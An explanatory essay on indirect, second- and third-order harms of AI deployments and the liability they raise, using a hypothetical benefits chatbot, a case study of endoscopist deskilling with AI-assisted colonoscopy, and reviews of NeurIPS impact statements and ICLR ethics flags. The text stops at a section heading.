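# Second- and third-order harms of AI deployments, and the liability they create

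## What counts as an indirect harm, and how legal responsibility works

Indirect harms of artificial intelligence (AI) reach people through how other people, organisations or markets respond to an AI system. Direct harms are more familiar, such as when a lending model rejects a creditworthy applicant or someone acts on a legal rule that a chatbot invented. Indirect harms include staff losing skills because they rely on a tool, or a service closing because the tool seemed to replace it. They matter to anyone who builds, deploys or pays for AI, partly because compensation law developed around direct injuries and is poorly suited to indirect ones.

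### Three orders of harm

In a hypothetical case, a public agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. A claimant asks whether she must report a three-week temporary job, and the chatbot tells her no. The agency later finds out about the job and demands $900 back. Her loss is a first-order harm, which is harm that a particular output or action of an AI system causes to someone who uses the system or someone it makes a decision about.

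Meanwhile, calls to the agency's advice line have fallen by a third, so the agency lays off most of its advisers. A man with a complicated disability claim, who has never used the chatbot, now has nobody to ask and misses a payment he should have received. This is second-order harm, which arises because people or organisations change their behaviour in response to the system. It can happen even if all the chatbot's answers are right, in which case calls would probably fall faster and the layoffs might go deeper.

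Third-order harms occur when markets, institutions or other AI developers adapt to the earlier changes, including by building more dangerous systems. In the benefits example, other agencies notice the savings and do the same. Colleges stop training benefits advisers, and after some years nobody knows the rules well enough to check the answers. A software company sees the demand and sells a new system that decides claims by itself.

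The first step resembles a real case. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Three Harvard researchers quoted there would treat such a bot roughly as the law treats a small dog with a known owner, so the agency behind it would have to fix the mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. That would deal with the claimant's $900 but do nothing for the man who lost his adviser.

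The orders have no standard definition, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The claimant who believes the chatbot also changes her behaviour in response to it, but her loss is first-order because one identifiable answer led to it.

A better-established scheme comes from safety testing. The Google DeepMind paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, the evaluator tests the system alone, for example by measuring how often the chatbot misstates a rule. At the human-interaction layer, the evaluator also studies the people who use the system, including which claimants believe the answers and what they do next. At the systemic-impact layer, the evaluator examines the system's impact on the society, economy and natural environment around it.

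Layers and orders don't line up one to one. Layers describe where to look for a harm, and orders describe how far along a chain of causes it falls. Explaining the $900 loss takes two layers, because a wrong answer causes no loss until somebody relies on it. Weidinger and colleagues also stress that their layers have gradual boundaries and no chronological order, while a third-order harm by definition comes after the changes that prompted it. The layoffs and the wider loss of expertise both belong at the systemic layer, where Weidinger and colleagues give the examples of labour markets, trust in public media and the water that data centres use. The third order also includes a rival developer building something riskier.

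Their survey covered the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and few tested the other two. They explain that systemic effects are hard to assess because the systems are complex and noisy, and because some effects appear only at large scale. The count is now three years old, but researchers still use the scheme, as in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

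### Who is in the chain

The benefits example involves six parties. A funder, perhaps a foundation that supports better public services, pays for the project. A model developer trains the general-purpose language model. An application developer turns that model into a benefits adviser, and the agency, as deployer, offers it to the public. The claimant is the user. The man with the disability claim is an affected outsider.

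Percy and Garcez explain why the two developers need separate names. In the early 2020s, accountability could reasonably focus on the team or company that made the application. Since then, many applications have come to rely on the same large language models, whose owners revise them without published schedules and in ways that the companies building on them poorly understand. An application developer might test the benefits chatbot in March and have a different model answering the questions by June.

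Lists of responsible parties tend to leave somebody out, and the two described here both omit funders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a matrix of what each stakeholder is responsible for at each stage of a system's life. Its stakeholders include organisational leaders and the communities a system affects, and it reports a trial of its method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help.

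Contracts usually link adjacent parties in the chain, so the agency has one with the application developer, and the application developer has one with the model developer. The outsider typically has no contract with any of them. If he wants compensation, he will generally have to rely on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contract.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

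Most tort liability in the United States arises from negligence, which Porcaro (2026) describes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a harm. Common-law courts divide a negligence claim into elements, and the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove all of them.

The first is duty, which means the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Courts readily find a duty when carelessness injures someone's body or property, but they are much more reluctant when the loss is only money. That is already a difficulty for the benefits claimant, and public agencies often have some immunity as well.

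Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and one answer in 500 costs somebody $900. The expected loss is 200 × $900, or $180,000. If a human check on the riskier questions would cost $60,000 and prevent two-thirds of that loss, or $120,000, an agency that skips it is careless under this formula. Courts seldom have such precise figures, and with the most advanced models they may not even have an agreed precaution whose cost they could estimate. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that a plaintiff would first have to establish what counts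 as reasonable care in training, testing and containing such a model, when developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned (whether it pursues the goals they meant it to have) and the defendant holds the evidence.

The next element is factual cause, usually tested by asking whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach. Proximate cause then limits how far down the chain of causation liability runs. It depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm, even if they could not have foreseen the exact wording of the chatbot's answer. Another person's free decision between the breach and the loss can also break the chain, though less readily if that decision was itself predictable. The last element is damage, meaning an actual loss to an identifiable person.

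The claimant with the $900 bill has a decent case on most of this. She has a transcript, a date and a sum, and wrong answers are an obvious risk of an advice bot. The man with the disability claim has a weaker case at every step. It's unclear who owed him a duty to keep the telephone line open, since courts are reluctant to second-guess how a public body spends its budget and the application developer never dealt with him. He'd have to show that the agency would have kept its advisers if there had been no chatbot, even though it may have been cutting everything that year. The agency's own decision also came between the software and his loss.

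Third-order harms may have no suitable defendant. Each agency that copies the first contributes only slightly to the profession's decline, so each can truthfully say that the decline would have happened without it. The loss is spread in small amounts across people who can't be sure they have suffered it, and some of it has not happened yet. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, treats future harms and complicated causation as both obstacles to liability and arguments for regulation. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that organisations that build AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society.

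An indirect claim can still succeed. If the application developer promised in its sales pitch that the agency could cut its advisers by half, the layoffs were plainly foreseeable. But foreseeability is only one element of the claim, and the man would still have to prove the others.

Recent legislation has not reduced this difficulty. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue comparative fault (that others, including the plaintiff, share the blame), according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. An indirect claim is most likely to fail on those points.

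### Other routes to compensation

In a strict liability claim, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, but still has to prove causation and damage. Strict liability applies, for example, to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

Misrepresentation is a false statement that somebody reasonably relied on and was harmed by relying on. Negligent misrepresentation is often a more natural claim for bad advice, because courts have long allowed it, within limits, for purely financial loss. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements made to others. With a chatbot, one dispute is whether the company behind it is more like a telephone carrier or a newspaper. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts the carrier, which isn't liable for the words it transmits, with the newspaper, which is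 liable for the words it prints.

A contractual indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. It can shift the cost from the agency to the application developer, but it ordinarily gives the injured outsider no new claim.

### Liability, moral responsibility and reputation

Legal liability is narrower than responsibility. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* offers a workable distinction: responsibility covers an actor's duties and causal contribution, accountability covers the mechanisms that make the actor explain and answer for them, and liability covers the legal consequences that may follow harm. Philosophers define the terms a little differently. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three things: authorship of an action and liability for it; a duty of care for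 some task; and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons.

The foundation that paid for the benefits chatbot may be morally responsible for harm without being legally liable. The man who lost his adviser almost certainly has no legal claim against it. Yet the foundation chose to pay, could have asked what would happen to the advice line, and, in Buddeberg's last sense of responsibility, owes him reasons. Its moral responsibility depends on what it could have expected and on what would have happened had it not funded the project (the counterfactual). If the agency would have bought the same chatbot anyway, the foundation's money changed little. A company can also be liable without being to blame, because under strict liability it may have to pay even if it was careful.

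Reputational damage depends on what people believe, and it can come before a court rules. A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew its nH Predict tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still undecided when Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, described the wider dispute it had started over whether to blame the engineers, the company, the case managers or the AI. The public can also direct its anger at the wrong people. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, use the backlash against Taylor Swift's alleged use of AI in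 a music video to argue that moralising about individual users takes pressure off corporations and governments. Bad press, or the lack of it, is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is legally or morally at fault.

### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". According to a summary by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, holding a person responsible requires knowledge and control, but people can hardly predict or control a machine that goes on learning. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks the gap is largely an illusion. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, starts from the fact that somebody must specify what a system should optimise before it can learn anything. Further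 human choices follow, and he sorts them into five layers, numbered from zero.

| Layer in Hilbert's scheme | Actors he names | A choice in the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investor, AI developer | Rewarding answers that users rate as helpful, whether or not they match the rules |
| 1. Training and alignment | AI developer | Training on out-of-date benefit rules |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Offering the bot to claimants with no route to a human |
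| 3. User interaction | End user, consumer | Asking about the temporary job |
| 4. Duty of care after release | End user, consumer, operator | Leaving the bot running after complaints arrive |

An American health-risk algorithm shows how much layer 0 can matter. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, which made it harder for Black patients to get extra care than for White patients who were less sick.

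At each layer, Hilbert first considers attribution, meaning whether the choice was the party's own and how specifically it intended the output. He then considers causation, which covers whether the choice caused the harm, whether that category of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. Finally, he apportions liability under ordinary comparative-fault rules. Where nobody can separate the contributions, he would apply joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff recover the whole sum from any one defendant.

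Hilbert argues that unpredictable output doesn't break the chain of causation, using dice as an example. The maker of a fair die chooses the distribution of results but not any single roll. Suppose the same number coming up five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for one number named in advance, but for any number it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. Over ten million sets of five rolls, the maker should expect about 7,700 accidents. The maker can't predict who will have them, but knows they will happen and can redesign the die or print a warning. This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it fits what courts already mean by a foreseeable kind of harm.

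Hilbert's treatment of funders is less developed. He places the investor with the developer at layer 0 and writes that the causal analysis is direct for an explicit design objective, since "the investor or developer chose this objective". Few funders choose a loss function, though a foundation that makes its grant conditional on cutting call volume by 40% comes closer to what he describes than one that funds "better public services". Merely supplying money doesn't ordinarily make anyone liable in tort. The nearest case he cites is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks, which goes well beyond supplying money.

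His claim that courts are converging on accountability is also stronger than his cases support. Of the four landmark cases he relies on, one, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, had gone to a jury, which awarded punitive damages. The rulings he cites in *Garcia*, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Anderson v. TikTok* let claims go forward without finding anyone liable. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a rival scheme in a white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. To decide when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional, they start with the conduct itself and weigh five factors, including how persistently the system pursued a goal and whether its makers designed it to win trust. Courts have adopted neither scheme as a legal test.

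Hilbert concedes four gaps: dividing responsibility among many firms, proving fault inside an opaque model, harms that surface only after deployment, and remedies too slow for the technology. He looks to the Superfund law on toxic-waste clean-up to divide responsibility. Under that law, a single contributor can face the whole bill unless it shows that the harm can be divided and which part it caused. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* reports that he would address the problem of proving fault by presuming inadequate care once foreseeable harm occurs and letting the company use its safety records to rebut that presumption.

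These repairs would help the claimant with the $900 bill a great deal. They would help the man without an adviser much less, because Hilbert's layers trace how an output came about, and nothing the chatbot wrote caused his loss. People at the agency deliberately chose to lay off its staff. One could stretch layer 2 or layer 4 to cover that choice, but he would still have to show that the agency owed him an adviser. The agencies that copied the first each made their own choices, and the loss of everyone able to check the answers can't be traced to any one agency's choices.

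## AI-assisted colonoscopy: mapping the harms of a tool that works

The hypothetical housing-benefit chatbot eventually left nobody able to check its answers. Doctors have looked for a similar loss of ability in colonoscopy. In this examination, a specialist (an endoscopist) inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI software that analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

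Hospitals commonly judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI seems to raise this rate. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which it rose by a fifth in relative terms. The software can also help where there are no specialists. In *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, the combined rate of a family doctor and two surgeons at a rural centre rose from 30.1% to 35.8%. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, no randomised trial has yet shown that fewer people get bowel cancer or die of it as a result.

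### Detection with the AI switched off

Four Polish endoscopy centres installed the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compared the doctors' results on days without AI with their results before the software was installed.

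The comparison covered 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

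If AI caused the drop, the harm is second-order, because a patient whose adenoma went unnoticed on a day without AI had no contact with the software.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before it was introduced. Across both kinds of day, the centres' detection rate after they installed the tool was 24.0%. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Even so, Budzyń and colleagues infer that when the same doctors examine both groups in a trial, they may find fewer adenomas in the group without AI than they would have if they had never used it, which would make the software look better than it is.

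### Other explanations for the drop

The study was observational, so other changes at the time may have affected its results. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, for example. That freed capacity for people on waiting lists, and the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

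Workload could even explain the detection rate on the AI days. If rushing lowered the doctors' detection rate by six percentage points on all days and using the software raised it by three, the rate would have been 22.4% without AI and 25.4% with it, almost exactly what the centres recorded.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger (a median age of 59 rather than 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. With adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the adjustment only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period.

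The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though chance could explain the men's smaller drop. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high. The paper acknowledges that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Several doctors wrote to the journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but called it skill reallocation. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori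 replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that the field needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### Contrary results

The best contrary evidence came in June 2026, from a study that Mori also worked on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

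For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, that last figure was not significantly different from the share before AI. So the software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did measurably worse after it was removed than before it was introduced.

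These results don't directly contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a modest effect, too. By the standard formula, researchers need about 1,370 examinations per phase for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The experienced group did just over 1,000 per phase, and the less experienced group did 476 in the last phase.

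A longer study points the same way as the Norwegian one. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists at one centre for three years, as *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) recounts. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas went on improving in examinations without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish drop was worst among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since the Polish study had none.)

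The Polish study therefore remains nearly the only direct evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no such evidence in any other study of clinicians. The Polish study may well be wrong, but anyone deciding whether to build or fund such a tool still has to decide what to do about the possibility of deskilling. A consequence map is one way to organise that decision.

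### Building a consequence map

A consequence map sets out how people may respond to a project and what those responses may lead to. It begins with the intended effect, worded so that it could turn out to be false. "Better colonoscopy" is too vague. "Doctors using the software find adenomas in 34% of patients instead of 28%, and fewer of those patients later get cancer" is specific enough to check against the trials, which support only the claim about detection.

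The next step is to list who will behave differently. Endoscopists are the obvious group, but trainees may also change how they practise, managers may change how many examinations they book in a day, and researchers may run their next trial with doctors who are used to AI. The list should also include people who never use the tool but depend on someone who does.

For each change, the team then asks what it would cause, and what that would cause in turn. Each link needs a mechanism. The worry that "doctors lose skill" becomes testable when it is stated as a sequence: doctors wait for the box to appear, so their eyes cover less of the bowel wall and they miss growths when there is no box. Some evidence supports the first part. In another letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which AI reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled during the examination.

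For each link, the team then records the probability (assuming the previous link has happened), the severity, the evidence and who could prevent it. The team also records an early indicator it can measure before the harm becomes widespread.

The table applies this to five years at a clinic that uses AI in most of its examinations. The probabilities are rough judgements, and colleagues drawing up a real map will probably disagree about them.

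| Link | Probability | Severity | Evidence | Who could prevent it | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. First-order: the software flags harmless growths, so doctors remove more of them | 90% | Low for each patient | Good; pooled studies put the increase at 11–39% | Manufacturer, doctors | Share of removed growths that prove harmless |
| B. Second-order: doctors rely on the boxes and find fewer adenomas unaided | 40% | Moderate; most adenomas never become cancer | Mixed | Clinic, by scheduling practice without AI | Detection rate on days without AI |
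| C. Second-order: managers trust the software and book more examinations per day | 20% | Moderate | None; the Polish workload rose for another reason | Clinic managers | Inspection time per examination |
| D. Third-order, after B: teachers who seldom work unaided stop teaching it | 30% | High; new specialists can't tell when the software is wrong | Weak | Training programmes, professional societies | Trainees' results in tests without AI |
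| E. Third-order, after D: the clinic can't manage without its vendor, so it must accept a price rise or cancel patients during an outage | 50% | High while it lasts | None in colonoscopy | Hospital buyers, through contract terms and a fallback plan | Examinations postponed when the software is down |
| F. Third-order, after B: comparison groups in trials get worse, and health systems buy tools on inflated evidence | 30% | Moderate, but across many hospitals | Suggested by the Polish figures | Trial designers, funders | Comparison group's detection rate against its rate before AI |

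The evidence for D and E comes mostly from other kinds of work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. This suggests people can finish a task with AI without picking up the skill, which would matter a great deal for trainees. Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. By the time it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

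### How bad would link B be?

Whether AI improves detection overall depends mostly on how often doctors work without it. Suppose a clinic does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and uses AI in 90% of them. If AI raises the 28.4% detection rate by a fifth, or 5.7 points, doctors find adenomas in about 102 more patients a year. If unaided detection falls by 6 points, they miss adenomas in 12 patients that they would have found before. Overall, the clinic still finds adenomas in about 90 more patients a year.

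More generally, if *s* is the share of examinations with AI, *g* the gain with it and *d* the loss without it, the change in the clinic's detection rate is *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *d*. With these figures, the change is zero when *s* is about 51%. A clinic that shares one AI machine between two rooms might therefore see no improvement in its detection rate. The Polish centres used AI in 53% of their examinations in the second period.

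This calculation supports the physician Robert Wachter's point, in Rosenbluth's article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without hurting anyone. Few doctors today, for example, could examine a heart without a stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, replies in the same article that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train the software at one point in time, and its performance can decline as the world changes. The formula leaves out this decline. If doctors can no longer find adenomas unaided, *g* could shrink without anyone noticing.

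Severity also depends on which growths the doctors miss. The Polish doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination both before and after. That's mildly encouraging, but the margin of error was about half that figure in either direction.

### Where to stop

Consequences have further consequences, so a map of them needs a stopping rule. A sensible rule is to follow a branch only while the next consequence could change a decision about design, funding or release and someone can name a sign that it is happening.

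The branch from B through D to E has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. That is high enough to justify a clause in the purchase contract and an annual drill without the software, so E stays on the map. A further step might be that the vendor, with its customers unable to leave, sells a machine that examines patients with no specialist in the room. If that has a 10% chance after E, the probability of the longer branch is 0.6%. The branch can end at E, because the extra step would not change what the clinic does today, and the clinic would hear about such a product long before having to decide whether to buy one.

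The multiplication covers only one route to the autonomous machine. A vendor could build it for other reasons, so the 0.6% is a poor guide to how likely the machine is overall. If nobody can find an indicator for a very severe outcome, the outcome should still be kept on a separate list, with a person responsible for it and a review date.

### Could a patient sue?

Foreseeability would be much easier to prove than causation, because the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in a 2019 guideline, two years before the Polish centres installed their software. If 40 in every 100 patients have an adenoma, then at the Polish detection rates unaided doctors would have missed about 12 of those 40 before AI and about 18 afterwards. A patient in the second group can show that the doctor missed an adenoma, but only about 6 of the 18 misses come from the drop in detection,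 so the chance that the drop caused hers is about one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that the alleged cause is more likely than not, although some will compensate a medical patient for a lost chance. She might still win by showing that the doctor was careless on the day, but that would be an ordinary negligence case that didn't depend on AI.

A manufacturer or funder who had good reason to expect the drop would share moral responsibility for it, even though no patient could prove she was one of the six.

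### What a developer or funder could have measured

Much of this would have taken little work. Two of the Polish researchers collected the data from existing examination reports in seven months, and the European Commission, which helped pay for the study, could have asked for the same comparison before the software was installed.

Before launch, the developer needs each clinic's unaided detection rate, inspection times and reasons for examination. Individual doctors' rates are too noisy to be very useful. A doctor whose true rate is 28% could easily score from 20% to 37% over 100 examinations. Even for a whole group, detecting a six-point fall takes about 820 examinations in each period, and a three-point fall takes about 3,400. The team should also agree in advance how large a fall would make it act. Some hospitals already screen tools at this stage. Banner Health, an American hospital system,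 reviews every AI tool before its trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

After launch, the most useful step would be to give clinics the software in random order. Clinics still waiting would show how the season or a busier schedule affects detection without AI, which is the comparison the Polish study lacked. Clinics that have the software should keep some days without it and, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, audit performance with and without AI separately. A final phase with the AI removed, as in Norway, would show whether any loss in detection lasts.

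Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. More practice without AI is the obvious response if detection does fall, but nobody has shown that it works, so a funder might reasonably pay for a trial of it too.

### Futures wheels and consequence scanning

Two older methods cover parts of this process. One is the futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971. A group writes a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings. The method is good at finding distant effects such as vendor dependence, but it doesn't show which effects are more likely or require anyone to act on them.

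Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, is a meeting that a team holds repeatedly while developing a product. The team asks what intended and unintended consequences a feature might have, and which of them it wants to encourage or reduce. It then sorts them into those it can act on, those it can only influence and those it can only monitor. For the colonoscopy software, the team would probably put a named person in charge of the audit on days without AI. It would be less likely to identify the effect on other people's trials, because it concentrates on its own product.

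The wheel would be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for a project, and the scan to a developer preparing a release. Neither method supplies probabilities or evidence, or shows how well its participants foresee harm.

Even good evidence may leave most questions about downstream effects open. The scientists and officials whom Singapore convened in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research describe these effects as diffuse and systemic, which makes high-confidence conclusions difficult. They also think current research greatly neglects them. They recommend field tests that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. Early precautions may prove unnecessary, they note, but waiting for clear evidence can mean that nobody deals with the risk at all. In colonoscopy, six years passed between the European society's warning and the first measurement of unaided detection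 in clinics that used AI, and the results still conflict.

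## Impact statements and ethics review: can researchers foresee indirect harm?

A consequence map can include only the consequences that somebody thinks of. In colonoscopy, European endoscopists warned of deskilling in 2019, but they knew the clinics where the software would be used. Many AI researchers work several steps away from anyone their methods might affect, and it's less clear that they can foresee what other people will do with the results. Since 2020, a leading AI conference and a Stanford University funding programme have each required researchers to try to anticipate those uses.

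### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for AI research, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject papers on ethical grounds, so it was unclear how much the statement mattered.

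Most statements were short. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 of them and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% among theory papers but only 2% among applications papers. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, because a sentence about helping hospitals can be favourable without using any of those words. The team also cites a survey of 50 researchers, the vast majority of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement.

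In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements to identify the harms that researchers had thought of, which word counts don't show. They read 300 in random order, stopping when new ones added little. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on work appeared in 19 statements (6%), and some of those predicted higher productivity rather than lost jobs. The statements therefore rarely mentioned the kind of harm in the benefits example, where a man lost his adviser.

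Researchers occasionally identified indirect harms themselves. One team's algorithm could plan far more health interventions at once than a person could. The team warned that it might encourage automated calls and texts, which could displace community health workers. This is a second-order harm with a plausible mechanism.

Other statements were too general to be useful. One included the caveat that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That sentence would fit any paper on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and no later event could prove it wrong.

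Researchers had particular trouble with acceleration. About 10% of the statements discussed timing, including whether the work might make some outcome happen sooner, but they seldom went beyond "immediate" or "long-term". One team argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse them. This counterfactual argument may be correct for that paper, but nearly every paper improves on earlier work, so if they all used it, nobody would have to consider their combined effect.

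*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements (2021)* offers two explanations for weak impact statements. The downstream uses of research are hard to foresee, especially when the research is foundational. Researchers are also likely to spend their time on the paper rather than the statement if the statement barely affects acceptance. The high opt-out rate among theorists is consistent with both explanations, but better incentives would fix only the second problem.

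The longest statement suggests that more effort can improve the analysis. At 4,337 words, it accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and few research teams can spare people for such work.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The new wording at least made clear that the conference wanted to hear about harms. But any discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it, authors could use that page for something else.

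### What changes after an objection

Conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether these flags change the research. It followed papers from one submission to the next, whereas earlier work, such as Liu and colleagues' 2022 study of the discussions at NeurIPS 2021, had looked at single rounds of review.

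The researchers used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers and their reviews as well as accepted ones. Its reviewers flagged 2,498 papers from 2022 to 2026, 1,857 of which were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 and compared the parts that the reviewer had objected to. They saw no relevant change in 217. Another 153 had mainly changed the wording, for example by discussing limitations at greater length. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures that addressed the concern, such as removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety evaluation.

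The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. Reviewers at the next conference may never learn of the objection. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

The 17% is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because papers change between submissions anyway and some of the 76 might have changed without a flag. The study may also underestimate the effect. It couldn't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and it left out the other 641 flagged papers. ICLR presumably accepted most of those, and reviewers may have had more influence on them.

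### Making the grant depend on the review

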